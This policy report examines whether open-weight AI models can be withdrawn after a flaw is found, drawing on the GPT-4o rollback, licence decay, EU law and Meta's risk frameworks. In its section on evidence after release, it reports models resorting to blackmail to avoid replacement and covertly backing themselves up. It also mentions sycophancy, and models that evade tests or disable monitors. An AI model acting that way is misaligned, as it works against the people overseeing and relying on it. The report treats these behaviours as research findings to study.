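# Whether open-weight AI models can be withdrawn once misalignment is found

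## Why published weights cannot be recalled

An open-weight AI model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine what it produces from a given input. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has the files can run and alter the model on their own machine or on rented servers. The developer of a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, keeps the weights, and users send their requests to servers that the developer controls. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

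Withdrawing a model means that the developer stops supplying it, either by closing a service or by removing the files from a hosting platform, a site such as Hugging Face or ModelScope where people download weights. Recalling a model also means ending the use of copies that other people already have. Withdrawing a hosted model has the same effect as recalling it, since nobody outside the company has a copy, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after it is withdrawn.

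A developer might want to recall a model because of misalignment, a model's tendency to act on aims that its developers and users do not want, such as deceiving them. The most extreme form of this danger is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The developer might instead be worried about misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Writers on open weights often treat these dangers together, though they matter for recall in quite different ways.

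### How OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o

The clearest example of a company withdrawing a hosted model took less than a week. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened next.

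Its tests had missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had remarked that the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, and it went ahead on the strength of the user trial. Staff then spent two days watching early usage and user feedback. By Sunday they had no doubt that the model was misbehaving. (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the credit for detection to evaluators outside the company, who also found that the model encouraged self-harm.)

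Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. This quickly softened the behaviour without retraining. On Monday 28 April, the company began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Afterwards, all GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT ran on the older model.

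ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair. The rollback applied to all of them, including those who enjoyed the flattery, and none had to install anything, agree to the change or even know that something had gone wrong. It could not take back advice the model had already given, but it stopped the faulty version from giving more.

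OpenAI could do this because it alone held the weights, ran the servers, and still had an earlier version. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists other steps the developer of a hosted model can take after release: update safety filters, revoke a customer's access, monitor patterns of use, or shut the whole system down. Once users have downloaded the weights, Zhang argues, the developer can do none of these things to their copies.

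### The path of a released copy

Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, whose weights the company published in August 2025. Suppose OpenAI had discovered the same sycophancy in that model a few days after release.

Detection might have gone well with an open-weight model, perhaps better than for GPT-4o. Bengio and colleagues note that publishing weights lets more people study a model and look for faults, though it does not guarantee that anyone will find them. But the developer cannot see for itself how other people's copies are being used. OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o problem partly by watching its own traffic, and a copy running on somebody else's computer sends OpenAI no traffic. The decision to withdraw would be as easy as before. The third step, the switch, is difficult because there is no longer one place to make it.

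A developer loses most of its power over a copy of a model when someone downloads it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, concluded in its 2024 report on widely available weights that developers who publish weights can no longer control or see what end users do, and cannot rescind access. They also cannot patch or stop the downloaded copy. They can publish a corrected version, but the person with the old files has to choose to download it. The licence for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* gives the developer little control either. The model's page advertises the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to build on the model and deploy it commercially.

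The weights are easy to store. According to the same OpenAI page, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Larger models are harder to run, but storing them isn't much more difficult. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, comes in 96 files, and those in the middle of the sequence are about 17 gigabytes each. If the rest are of similar size, the whole model is roughly 1.6 terabytes and fits on one consumer hard drive.

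A developer can remove its model from the hosting platform, but this prevents new copies only if nobody has passed the files on. Anyone who has the files can post them under another name, hand them over privately, or share them through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another. Its designers built it so that no single party could control it. According to NTIA, the French company Mistral AI used BitTorrent to release its Mixtral 8x7B model in December 2023.

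Then people begin to change the model. Some fine-tune it, which means training it further, and this can add abilities or weaken safeguards. Others compress the weights to run on cheaper hardware, convert them to a different file format, or merge several models into one. The resulting models are called derivatives, and their number grows quickly. According to a tally posted on Hugging Face in the summer of 2025, DeepSeek's R1 had 550 derivatives within a week of its launch. In the same tally, three of the five most popular versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss models were conversions uploaded by two other groups, LM Studio and Unsloth. Those three had about 1.5 million downloads in total, compared with 2.4 million for OpenAI's own two versions.

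Derivatives can themselves be modified and republished. One Hugging Face user offers a version of gpt-oss-120b repacked from LM Studio's conversion, two steps removed from OpenAI's release. It had 479 downloads in a month. A developer trying to reach every user would have to trace many small derivatives like this one, and a fix for the original weights might not work on a derivative that somebody has since retrained. This last point is an inference from the fact that fine-tuning changes the numbers the fix would have to correct. Casper and colleagues add that these long supply chains, often spread over several jurisdictions, make it easier for a single participant to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to determine who is accountable for it.

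At the last stage, open weights reach ordinary users inside products. Hugging Face (2026) observed in its spring review of the field that start-ups now often use open models as default components; the company Thinking Machines built the model options of its product Tinker entirely on open weights. Users of such products may not know whose weights are inside them, and the developer of the weights may never learn that the products exist. Bengio and colleagues warn that such products inherit the underlying model's flaws, including any ability to evade monitoring.

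A company that serves an open-weight model from its own servers can switch all its customers to another version, much as OpenAI did. But the company makes that decision, rather than the model's developer, and it affects only the company's own customers.

### What the evidence supports

Nearly all the literature agrees that published weights cannot be recalled. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for advanced open models, describes them as having "no undo button". Bengio and colleagues write that a "wholesale rollback" of existing copies is impossible after public release. Hosting platforms can delist a model, which significantly hinders casual malicious users, but motivated people can still get it if someone has stored or rehosted it. Developers of open-weight models also cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Casper and colleagues likewise conclude that ending service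 to a model can make it much less accessible, but that no reliable method prevents people from using and sharing existing copies.

This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and also co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues, and Stephen Casper belonged to the report's writing group. But the claim hardly depends on their authority. It follows from two facts that nobody seriously disputes, that files copy perfectly and that anyone who holds a copy can run it without asking. NTIA had said much the same two years earlier, in a report that did not call for immediate restrictions on open weights. The argument shows that a developer cannot count on reaching every copy, but it does not show that most copies would stay in use after a warning, since that depends on how people behave.

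No one knows how many copies of a model's published weights exist. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million downloads a month of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3*, a leading model of 2026, showed 410,074 downloads in the preceding month, along with 3 fine-tuned and 37 compressed versions. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, which tracks open models, dates the release to 4 September 2026 and gives the same number of downloads for the past 30 days as for all time, so the whole count comes from the model's first weeks.

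None of these figures counts working copies. Download figures include requests from scripts and command-line tools, so Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls them "a very noisy metric", though it concedes that the field has nothing better. A company whose servers fetch the files each time they start will appear as many downloads, while a company that downloads the files once and copies them to a thousand machines will appear as one. People who use the model through another firm's service do not appear at all. Three million downloads a month might therefore mean far fewer than three million active copies, or conceivably more. The figure still shows that the copies are far too numerous and scattered for a developer to track down one by one.

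Open-weight models are also no longer weak. Raschka (2026) compared the scores of open-weight and proprietary models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found on 3 December 2026 that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the proprietary frontier by 93 days. In February, Bengio and colleagues had estimated the gap at less than a year. Flaws in the best hosted models may thus appear a few months later in models that nobody can roll back.

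### A door that opens one way

A developer that hosts a model can publish the weights later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are published. It can still keep its next model private or, as NTIA notes, build a closed product on top of an open model, but neither step recalls the weights already released.

Because published weights cannot be recalled, delaying their publication has value. In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually, for example first to vetted researchers and then to the public, so that problems can surface while it can still act on them. Meanwhile, other researchers and small firms go without a model they could have studied or adapted. The delay may also need to be long, as NTIA cites an estimate that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The developer can still withdraw a hosted model only as long as it keeps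 the weights secure. If the weights were stolen, it could not recall them, just as it could not if it had published them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft.

Because published weights cannot be recalled, each release also affects how the next one is assessed. Many analysts look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Earlier releases remain available, so each one raises the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in total risk even if each one looked acceptable.

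### Who would want to give a copy back

Most of the case against recall concerns misuse. Bengio and colleagues expect "motivated actors" to get past a delisting, and Zhang writes about terrorists and hackers. Such people want what the developer regrets releasing. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, it reported that the model's skill at cyberattack tasks had grown faster than the company expected. Somebody who downloaded the model for that skill has no reason to delete it, so a recall would have to work against their will. A public warning would advertise the model.

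With misalignment, by contrast, the holder usually has reason to give the model up. A hospital or a software firm that learns its model deceives its users will want to be rid of it. This is an inference from the definitions of the two dangers, and no one has measured it. If it is right, the developer needs to find the willing holders, tell them about the problem, and give them a replacement, rather than seize files from unwilling people. The next section discusses how far that can succeed.

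How much a partial recall achieves depends on how the model does harm. One copy of a dangerous model may be enough for a determined attacker, so recalling 99 per cent of copies might achieve very little. If a misaligned model does its harm through everyday use, the same recall would remove nearly all of that harm. It would achieve much less if a single running system could get beyond anyone's power to stop it, because one careless operator would then be enough.

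Honest users may also keep using a flawed model because they haven't heard about the flaw or don't see it as one. Users who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before launch appeared to like it. OpenAI didn't need their agreement to roll it back, but if the model had been released with open weights, some of them would probably have kept it.

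## What can still be done after a flaw is found

After a flaw is found in an open-weight model, the developer can delete the files it posted, ask other companies to stop serving the model, publish a corrected version with a warning, or invoke the licence. Governments can order some of these steps. All of them depend on other people's cooperation, and each affects a different set of copies.

### Deleting the files

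A developer controls its own pages on hosting platforms and can remove a model from them in minutes. On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a language model they had made by fine-tuning Mistral AI's open-weight Mixtral 8x22B, and the company deleted it within hours. The next day, in a post quoted by Android Authority, the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step before release. Microsoft pulled the model because of this omission and had not announced that it failed any test. Microsoft's rules also required approval from its Deployment Safety Board, which tests whether a model will produce things like violent content, according to an employee cited in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

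Several people downloaded WizardLM-2 during the few hours it was available and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported the following week.

Runway, a New York company, removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. The model had been public since 2022. Researchers at Stanford had found that LAION, an index of online images used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to sexual abuse images of children. They had also identified this older, lightly filtered version as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the removal came days after a Berkeley researcher, David Evan Harris, asked Runway why the model was still up. Runway called the removal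 a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained research models. The timing makes outside pressure a plausible cause, but Runway did not confirm it.

Volunteers had a replacement page running by early September. In November 2025, more than a year after the removal, the community copy on Hugging Face showed a count of 2.36 million, presumably downloads. Such counts are noisy, but the model was clearly still in wide use.

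A platform can also delete models on its own initiative, but only from its own site. After pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that recreate real people's likenesses. Users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) argues that deleting a model can still slow its spread. But users would look for a warning on the model's official page. If the developer deletes the whole page, people who search for the model will find someone's re-upload, which may not mention the flaw. People who already have a misaligned model mostly want to know about the problem, so the developer would do better to remove the files and leave the page up with an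 explanation.

### Asking companies to stop serving the model

A company that serves an open-weight model can cut off all its customers at once, but it has to agree to do so, and it may have its own view of the risk. OctoAI, a hosting company, was running WizardLM-2 almost as soon as Microsoft announced it, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". A developer searching for services that ran its model might not have recognised that name. After Microsoft withdrew the model, OctoAI published *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. DeepInfra was still selling access to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in September 2025, according to its *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page.

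Google had an easier task with Gemma, its family of open-weight models, because it ran the service involved. In the autumn of 2025, Gemma fabricated criminal allegations against Marsha Blackburn, a US senator, along with links to news articles that did not exist. Google removed the model from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* quoted Google's explanation that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, a use it had never intended. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) noted that developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface. The removal also did not change the model's behaviour or affect copies that people had already downloaded. On 21 November, Blackburn sent a second letter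 accusing Google of failing to respond meaningfully, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025).

Microsoft, Runway and Google did not cite misalignment when they withdrew their models. Microsoft had missed a test, Runway cited maintenance, and Google was dealing with false statements, which a model can make without any aim of its own. These cases show what happens to the files after a withdrawal, but they give little evidence of how people with copies would respond to news that a model deceives or works against them.

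### Evidence that arrives after release

Researchers have already found evidence of misalignment in a model with public weights. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and that June Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported tests of R1 and 15 other models in simulated offices.

In the main experiment, each model played "Alex", an AI agent that oversees a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. The researchers instructed it to serve American interests. From the emails it learned that the company was changing direction, that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it that day with a model that shared the new goals, and that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers closed off gentler options, for instance by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached. They ran 100 samples per model and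 counted how often each model resorted to blackmail.

| Model | Weights | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Hosted | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Hosted | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Hosted | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | Hosted | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | Open | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Open | 0% |

A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate to 12 per cent. No model misbehaved when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use, and the scenario was built to leave the model little choice, so the rates are a poor guide to how often R1 would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. The results show that a serious flaw can go unreported for months after release. They also show that open-weight models are not worse as a group,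 though they differ from closed models in what the developer can do once a flaw is found.

According to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. *From 8B to Frontier*, a test of 22 models posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, supports this, finding that recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI misbehaved in 0 to 1 per cent of runs in every condition, even when told that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight successor to R1, misbehaved in 100 per cent of runs in a simulated murder scenario.

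Lynch and colleagues also ran new scenarios in 2026, including some on models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which both publish their weights. In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment it has been told to run. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 interfered openly in 10 of 20 runs and covertly in one, when it made an unauthorised backup without telling the team. DeepSeek V4 interfered openly in 8 and never covertly. Google's hosted Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered covertly 11 times. The researchers caution against ranking models by these numbers because they tuned the scenario on Gemini and one of Anthropic's models. The sample of 20 runs is also small.

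### A corrected version and a warning

A developer can train a better model and urge people to switch. In principle, this message can reach anyone who has the flawed model, including people with private copies that no platform can see, but nobody has to switch.

The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a discouraging example. Its main community copy kept its large audience, although the person who posted an archival copy on Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page describes the model as several generations behind. Users may have stayed because their tools depended on it or because they preferred its light filtering.

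A warning can help even people who keep using the flawed model. After its blackmail tests, Anthropic advised caution about giving current models both sensitive information and little human oversight. A company running R1 could follow that advice the same day, without changing the weights, by requiring a person to approve outgoing emails. Instructing the model not to cause harm is less reliable, since models in the tests often disobeyed direct instructions of this kind. The developer could also publish a program that monitors the model's outputs. Anyone running the model could turn the program off, but those worried about deception would have good reason to leave it on.

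Finding the people who hold derivatives is harder. Researchers have developed ways to infer which base model a derivative came from, and to mark weights so that later copies remain identifiable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a determined person can defeat both. That matters less here than it would for catching criminals, because a firm that fine-tuned a model for customer service has no motive to hide the fact. But both methods require someone to inspect the model, and outsiders can't inspect a copy inside a company's private network.

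### Changing or enforcing the licence

The licence that comes with the weights could in theory cover every copy, including private ones, if it allowed the developer to end the right to use the model. Most popular licences do not allow this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found permissive licences on 61.4 per cent of the top 500 models, and argues that the most common of them, Apache 2.0, leaves no legal room for limits on later use. The copyright grant in Apache 2.0 is also expressly irrevocable, so people who received a model under it keep their rights even if the developer puts stricter terms on its next release.

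Some developers attach restrictions to their models. Responsible AI Licences usually add about 13 provisions on how people may use a model, according to *The AI Kill Switch*, an article from the US think tank CEPA. A developer can enforce these provisions only if it knows who is breaking them and if people using a derivative know that the terms exist. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge survives as derivatives are made.

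Researchers collected the records of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and traced 1,033,781 links from one model to another made from it. Of the original models from which others were made, 1,916 had licences that restricted their use, for example by banning surveillance or military applications. These had 133,812 descendants within ten steps. The researchers then used a program to search each model's licence for signs of such restrictions, with a precision of 96 per cent and a recall of 91 per cent on a sample checked by hand.

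Xu and colleagues found that the restrictions faded quickly, with a fitted half-life of 1.31 steps. On that curve, about 59 per cent of direct derivatives would still show the restriction, compared with 35 per cent of models two steps away and 12 per cent of those four steps away. An outsider could work out from public records which terms applied in 38 per cent of cases after one step. That share rose somewhat over the next three steps, then fell to 9 per cent at the seventh.

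A fine-tuned model keeps the original model's capabilities, but the weights don't contain the licence, so each new developer has to restate the terms by hand, and many leave the licence field blank. In a simulation, a rule that passed terms from original models to their fine-tuned versions made no difference until platforms enforced it on at least half of the unlabelled models, partly because many series of fine-tuned models have no stated terms to pass on. Requiring every model to declare a licence worked better.

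Other studies find similar losses. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that licences written for machine-learning models carried over in only 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application. The sample covers only the small minority of models that disclose their training data. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found a licensing risk or labelling conflict in 55.46 per cent of 908,449 related models, much of it due to poor record-keeping.

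None of these studies shows that the legal duties no longer apply. Xu and colleagues stress that a restriction can still bind someone who never saw it. Their data also come from one platform in one month. But a clause requiring users to stop using a model on request would be passed on through the same records as a ban on surveillance, so there is little reason to expect it to last longer.

### Legal orders

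Governments can compel people who would ignore a request, if they can identify them and have jurisdiction over them. The broadest current power is Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to use since 2 August 2026. It lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and can make any commitments the provider offers there binding. A provider that refuses the Commission's request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

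A recall under Article 93 of the EU AI Act would be straightforward for a hosted model. The developer of an open-weight model could delete its files, close its own service in Europe and notify the customers it knows about. But it could not disable a copy on, for example, a hospital's server, and Article 93 puts no duty on the hospital. The Act defines recall for AI systems, meaning the products built on models, as getting them returned, taken out of service or disabled. It has no separate definition for models, so it is unclear how much a developer would have to do to comply when it has no technical way to reach a copy.

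The Commission could also send requests to some of those who modify a model. Tse and colleagues explain that under the EU's rules, someone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its capabilities or systemic risk becomes a provider too. National authorities have separate powers over AI systems on the market. These might apply to a company selling a product that contains the flawed model, but are unlikely to apply to a person running it at home.

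SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the largest AI models, would have required developers to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they started training a model. Open-weight developers objected that they could never shut down strangers' copies, and the legislature narrowed the requirement to training runs, models and derivatives under the developer's own control. The narrowed requirement would not have covered downloaded copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

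Export controls can quickly take hosted models offline. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026). A company that had published the weights could have stopped only its own downloads and services. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, since the largest models need them, but restricting chips affects everything that someone with the weights runs and does little about models small enough for ordinary hardware.

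Private legal claims can also put pressure on platforms. In 2022 Stability AI, which had funded Stable Diffusion 1.5, asked Hugging Face to take down Runway's page, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. According to Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* thread, the platform flagged the page and waited for a formal request, but Stability's lawyers then dropped the claim. If they had persisted, Hugging Face might have removed the page, with the same result as when Runway deleted it two years later.

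### Locks and safeguards built in before release

Some researchers want to let developers keep some control over the weights after release. One idea is to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only after an authorised decryption step. Another is to store the keys in the graphics processor, where the user cannot easily copy them. If the developer could refuse a key, it could in principle switch off a model on someone else's machine. Tse and colleagues call these approaches promising but report that nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of a leading model. Because the developer could revoke the key, users would have something closer to a hosted model on their own premises, and might lose some of the independence that made open weights attractive.

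More work has gone into safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. Developers usually add safety training last, and further training can remove it. Methods meant to prevent this have mostly failed. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that people could undo the methods then available in minutes with a few dozen training examples. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still described robust resistance as hard to achieve.

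Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better than methods applied after training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats filtered out. The filtered models performed as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. Running the filter took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

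The filtered models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters each. They could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined such prompts with retraining. Developers also have to filter before anyone knows which flaws will turn up.

Filtering training data is also a defence against misuse, and its value against misalignment is much less clear. A developer can filter out texts about pathogens, but a tendency to deceive is not confined to a recognisable set of documents. Safeguards that resist retraining might even hinder repairs if they turned out to be flawed, because a hospital trying to repair its copy would face the same resistance as an attacker. With an ordinary open-weight model, the hospital can at least retrain its copy or apply somebody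 else's fix without waiting for the original developer.

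## Meta's promise to stop development at critical risk

A developer can avoid needing to recall a dangerous model by not publishing it. Meta (2025) promised in its Frontier AI Framework, issued on 3 February 2025, to stop developing a model if it reached what Meta called critical risk and Meta could not reduce that risk. In the same document, Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly.

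### The outcomes and the three levels

Meta began by identifying six catastrophes it wanted to prevent. Three concern cybersecurity: a fully automated break-in at a company with best-practice defences, the automated discovery and exploitation of serious unknown flaws in popular software, and widespread economic damage from long-running scams. The other three concern weapons: people with low or moderate skill obtaining known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact, skilled groups obtaining high-impact biological weapons, and well-resourced groups developing new ones.

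Under Meta's framework, an outcome qualified only if its harm was plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It also had to be something nobody could already cause at the same scale or cost with existing tools, so Meta built marginal risk into the framework from the start.

For each outcome, Meta described one or more threat scenarios, which are essential steps to the catastrophe, and planned to test its models against them. A model that gives no significant help with any scenario is a moderate risk, and Meta may release it. A model that helps significantly with a scenario, but not enough to make it possible, is a high risk. Meta will not release it, and tries to reduce the risk to moderate while only a core research team has access.

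A model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario and the risk "cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context". Meta considers a scenario uniquely enabled only if it would not occur without that particular model. At this level, Meta restricts access to a small number of experts and stops development.

In practice, Meta first pauses development while it looks for ways to reduce the risk and checks whether any other barrier to the catastrophe remains. If it finds none, it cannot resume development until it has found adequate mitigations.

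### An example

Suppose Meta trains a model that is good at hacking and plans to publish its weights. The relevant threat scenario is an automated attack on a fully patched company network, from first intrusion to theft or ransom, for much less than the black-market price.

If the model only explains techniques that attackers can easily look up, it is a moderate risk and Meta can publish it. If it greatly speeds up the search for a way in, but a skilled person still has to run the attack, it is a high risk and Meta has to hold it back.

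Now suppose that the model can run the whole attack and that no other available tool can. Meta must decide whether it can mitigate the risk in an open release. It could train the model to refuse such requests, but people can often undo that training once they have the weights, so the model would be rated critical. Meta would then pause development and look for remaining barriers. If attackers still had no way to collect a ransom without being caught, for example, Meta could add that step to the framework as a new scenario and lower the model's rating to high, although the model would still be unfit for release.

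Meta could also avoid stopping development by changing how it plans to release the model, because the test refers to the *proposed* deployment. If Meta hosted the model on its own servers, it could filter requests and ban abusive customers. If this reduced the risk enough, the model would no longer count as critical and development could continue. This is a sensible result for anyone worried about open weights, since it encourages Meta to host its most dangerous models. But it means the promise often constrains how Meta releases a model rather than whether it builds one.

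The word "uniquely" also makes the promise depend on Meta's competitors. If another company had already published a model that could run the attack, the scenario could occur without Meta's model, so Meta's definition would not count its model as a critical risk. The model might still be a high risk, but Meta's promise would not require it to stop development.

### What the promise leaves out

All six outcomes involve people using a model to do harm, so discovering misalignment would not by itself have triggered Meta's 2025 promise. Meta mentioned deception only as an ability that could make its test results unreliable. A model that habitually deceived its users but was no help with weapons, hacking or fraud could therefore have counted as a moderate risk.

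The promise also takes effect before release. Meta planned to observe models already in use, assess whether its mitigations were adequate, and research better ways to monitor open models. It said it might re-evaluate some models after revising the framework. But it did not commit to withdrawing a published model, warning the people who had it, or giving them a corrected version. If Meta learned after publication that a model posed a critical risk, it could stop its own work, but other people could continue developing their copies.

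### Criticism of the thresholds

*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the cyber thresholds as very high and the commitment as very general. It also described the mitigations as unpromising, based on the details Meta had given.

The complaint about thresholds has some merit, because Meta's first cyber outcome required a break-in at a fully patched network protected by multi-factor authentication, and many real companies are easier to attack. Meta's examples of mitigations were fine-tuning, misuse filters, sanctions screening, location blocking, and staged release. Filters, screening, and location blocks offer little protection once somebody has the weights, which is when Meta most needed mitigations.

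Meta had reasons for writing the framework this way. The same ability can be used for good or harm, so a threshold based on ability alone could hold back useful models that pose no catastrophic risk. Meta kept some details of its threat scenarios private for security. It also argued that evaluation methods could not yet reliably quantify how much a model helps an attacker, and left that judgement to senior staff advised by experts. These reasons are reasonable, but the framework left outsiders with no way to check whether a particular model had crossed a threshold.

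### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter about giving everyone access to AI more capable than people. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he took a more cautious approach to open source than before, and Meta apparently no longer planned to release its most advanced models. The letter didn't amend the framework, so the duty to stop development remained. Over the following year, Meta released both open and proprietary models, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

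In April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it called "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework keeps the three levels but changes both the tests and the actions.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help with a threat scenario. Release. | The model could not contribute substantially to a threat scenario. Deploy. |
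| High | The model helps significantly but does not enable a scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could contribute substantially to a scenario. Deploy only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment. Stop development. | Further development could itself contribute substantially to a scenario, or deployment meets the 2025 test. Develop further only with sufficient mitigations. |

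Meta's change log describes the critical level as moving from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Under the new framework, Meta must still stop development at that level unless it has completed its risk assessments and shown that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The 2025 version also allowed development to resume once Meta found adequate mitigations, so the two requirements differ less than their labels suggest.

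The new test is stricter in one respect, since a model need only be a material factor in a threat scenario to become critical, even while Meta is still developing it. Meta also broadened the first cyber outcome to cover networks with security typical of their kind, though the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. However, Meta's own staff decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and either of them can approve deployment. Meta's board oversees compliance, and a board committee has power over release criteria. The committee could make the criteria stricter or looser, but its power does not in itself oblige anyone to stop a model.

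The 2026 framework also covers loss of control, which brings misalignment within its scope. Meta focuses on two failures, losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in operation. For example, a model might behave well only when it recognises a test, or it might disable the software that monitors it. Meta first checks whether a model has abilities that would make such failures possible, such as completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. If it does, Meta runs harder tests and also tests how the model tends to behave.

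Meta gave example thresholds for some of these tests. A model should score at least 40 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty, at most 50 per cent on Agent Misalignment, and at least 80 per cent on BioTIER, which measures whether models refuse dangerous biological requests. The MASK threshold is low enough that every model compared in Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* passed. Meta's Muse Spark scored 89.1, and the lowest-scoring model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.1. The BioTIER threshold would exclude some leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 74.7, and Gemini, which scored 61.5. Muse Spark scored 98.0.

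The new framework covers open and closed releases, and has specific tests for open ones. Meta has to consider attackers who can retrain the model. Before publishing weights, it has to train the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable somebody else could make it. This is a good test for a release that Meta cannot reverse, because it measures what other people could make the model do rather than what it does with its safeguards on.

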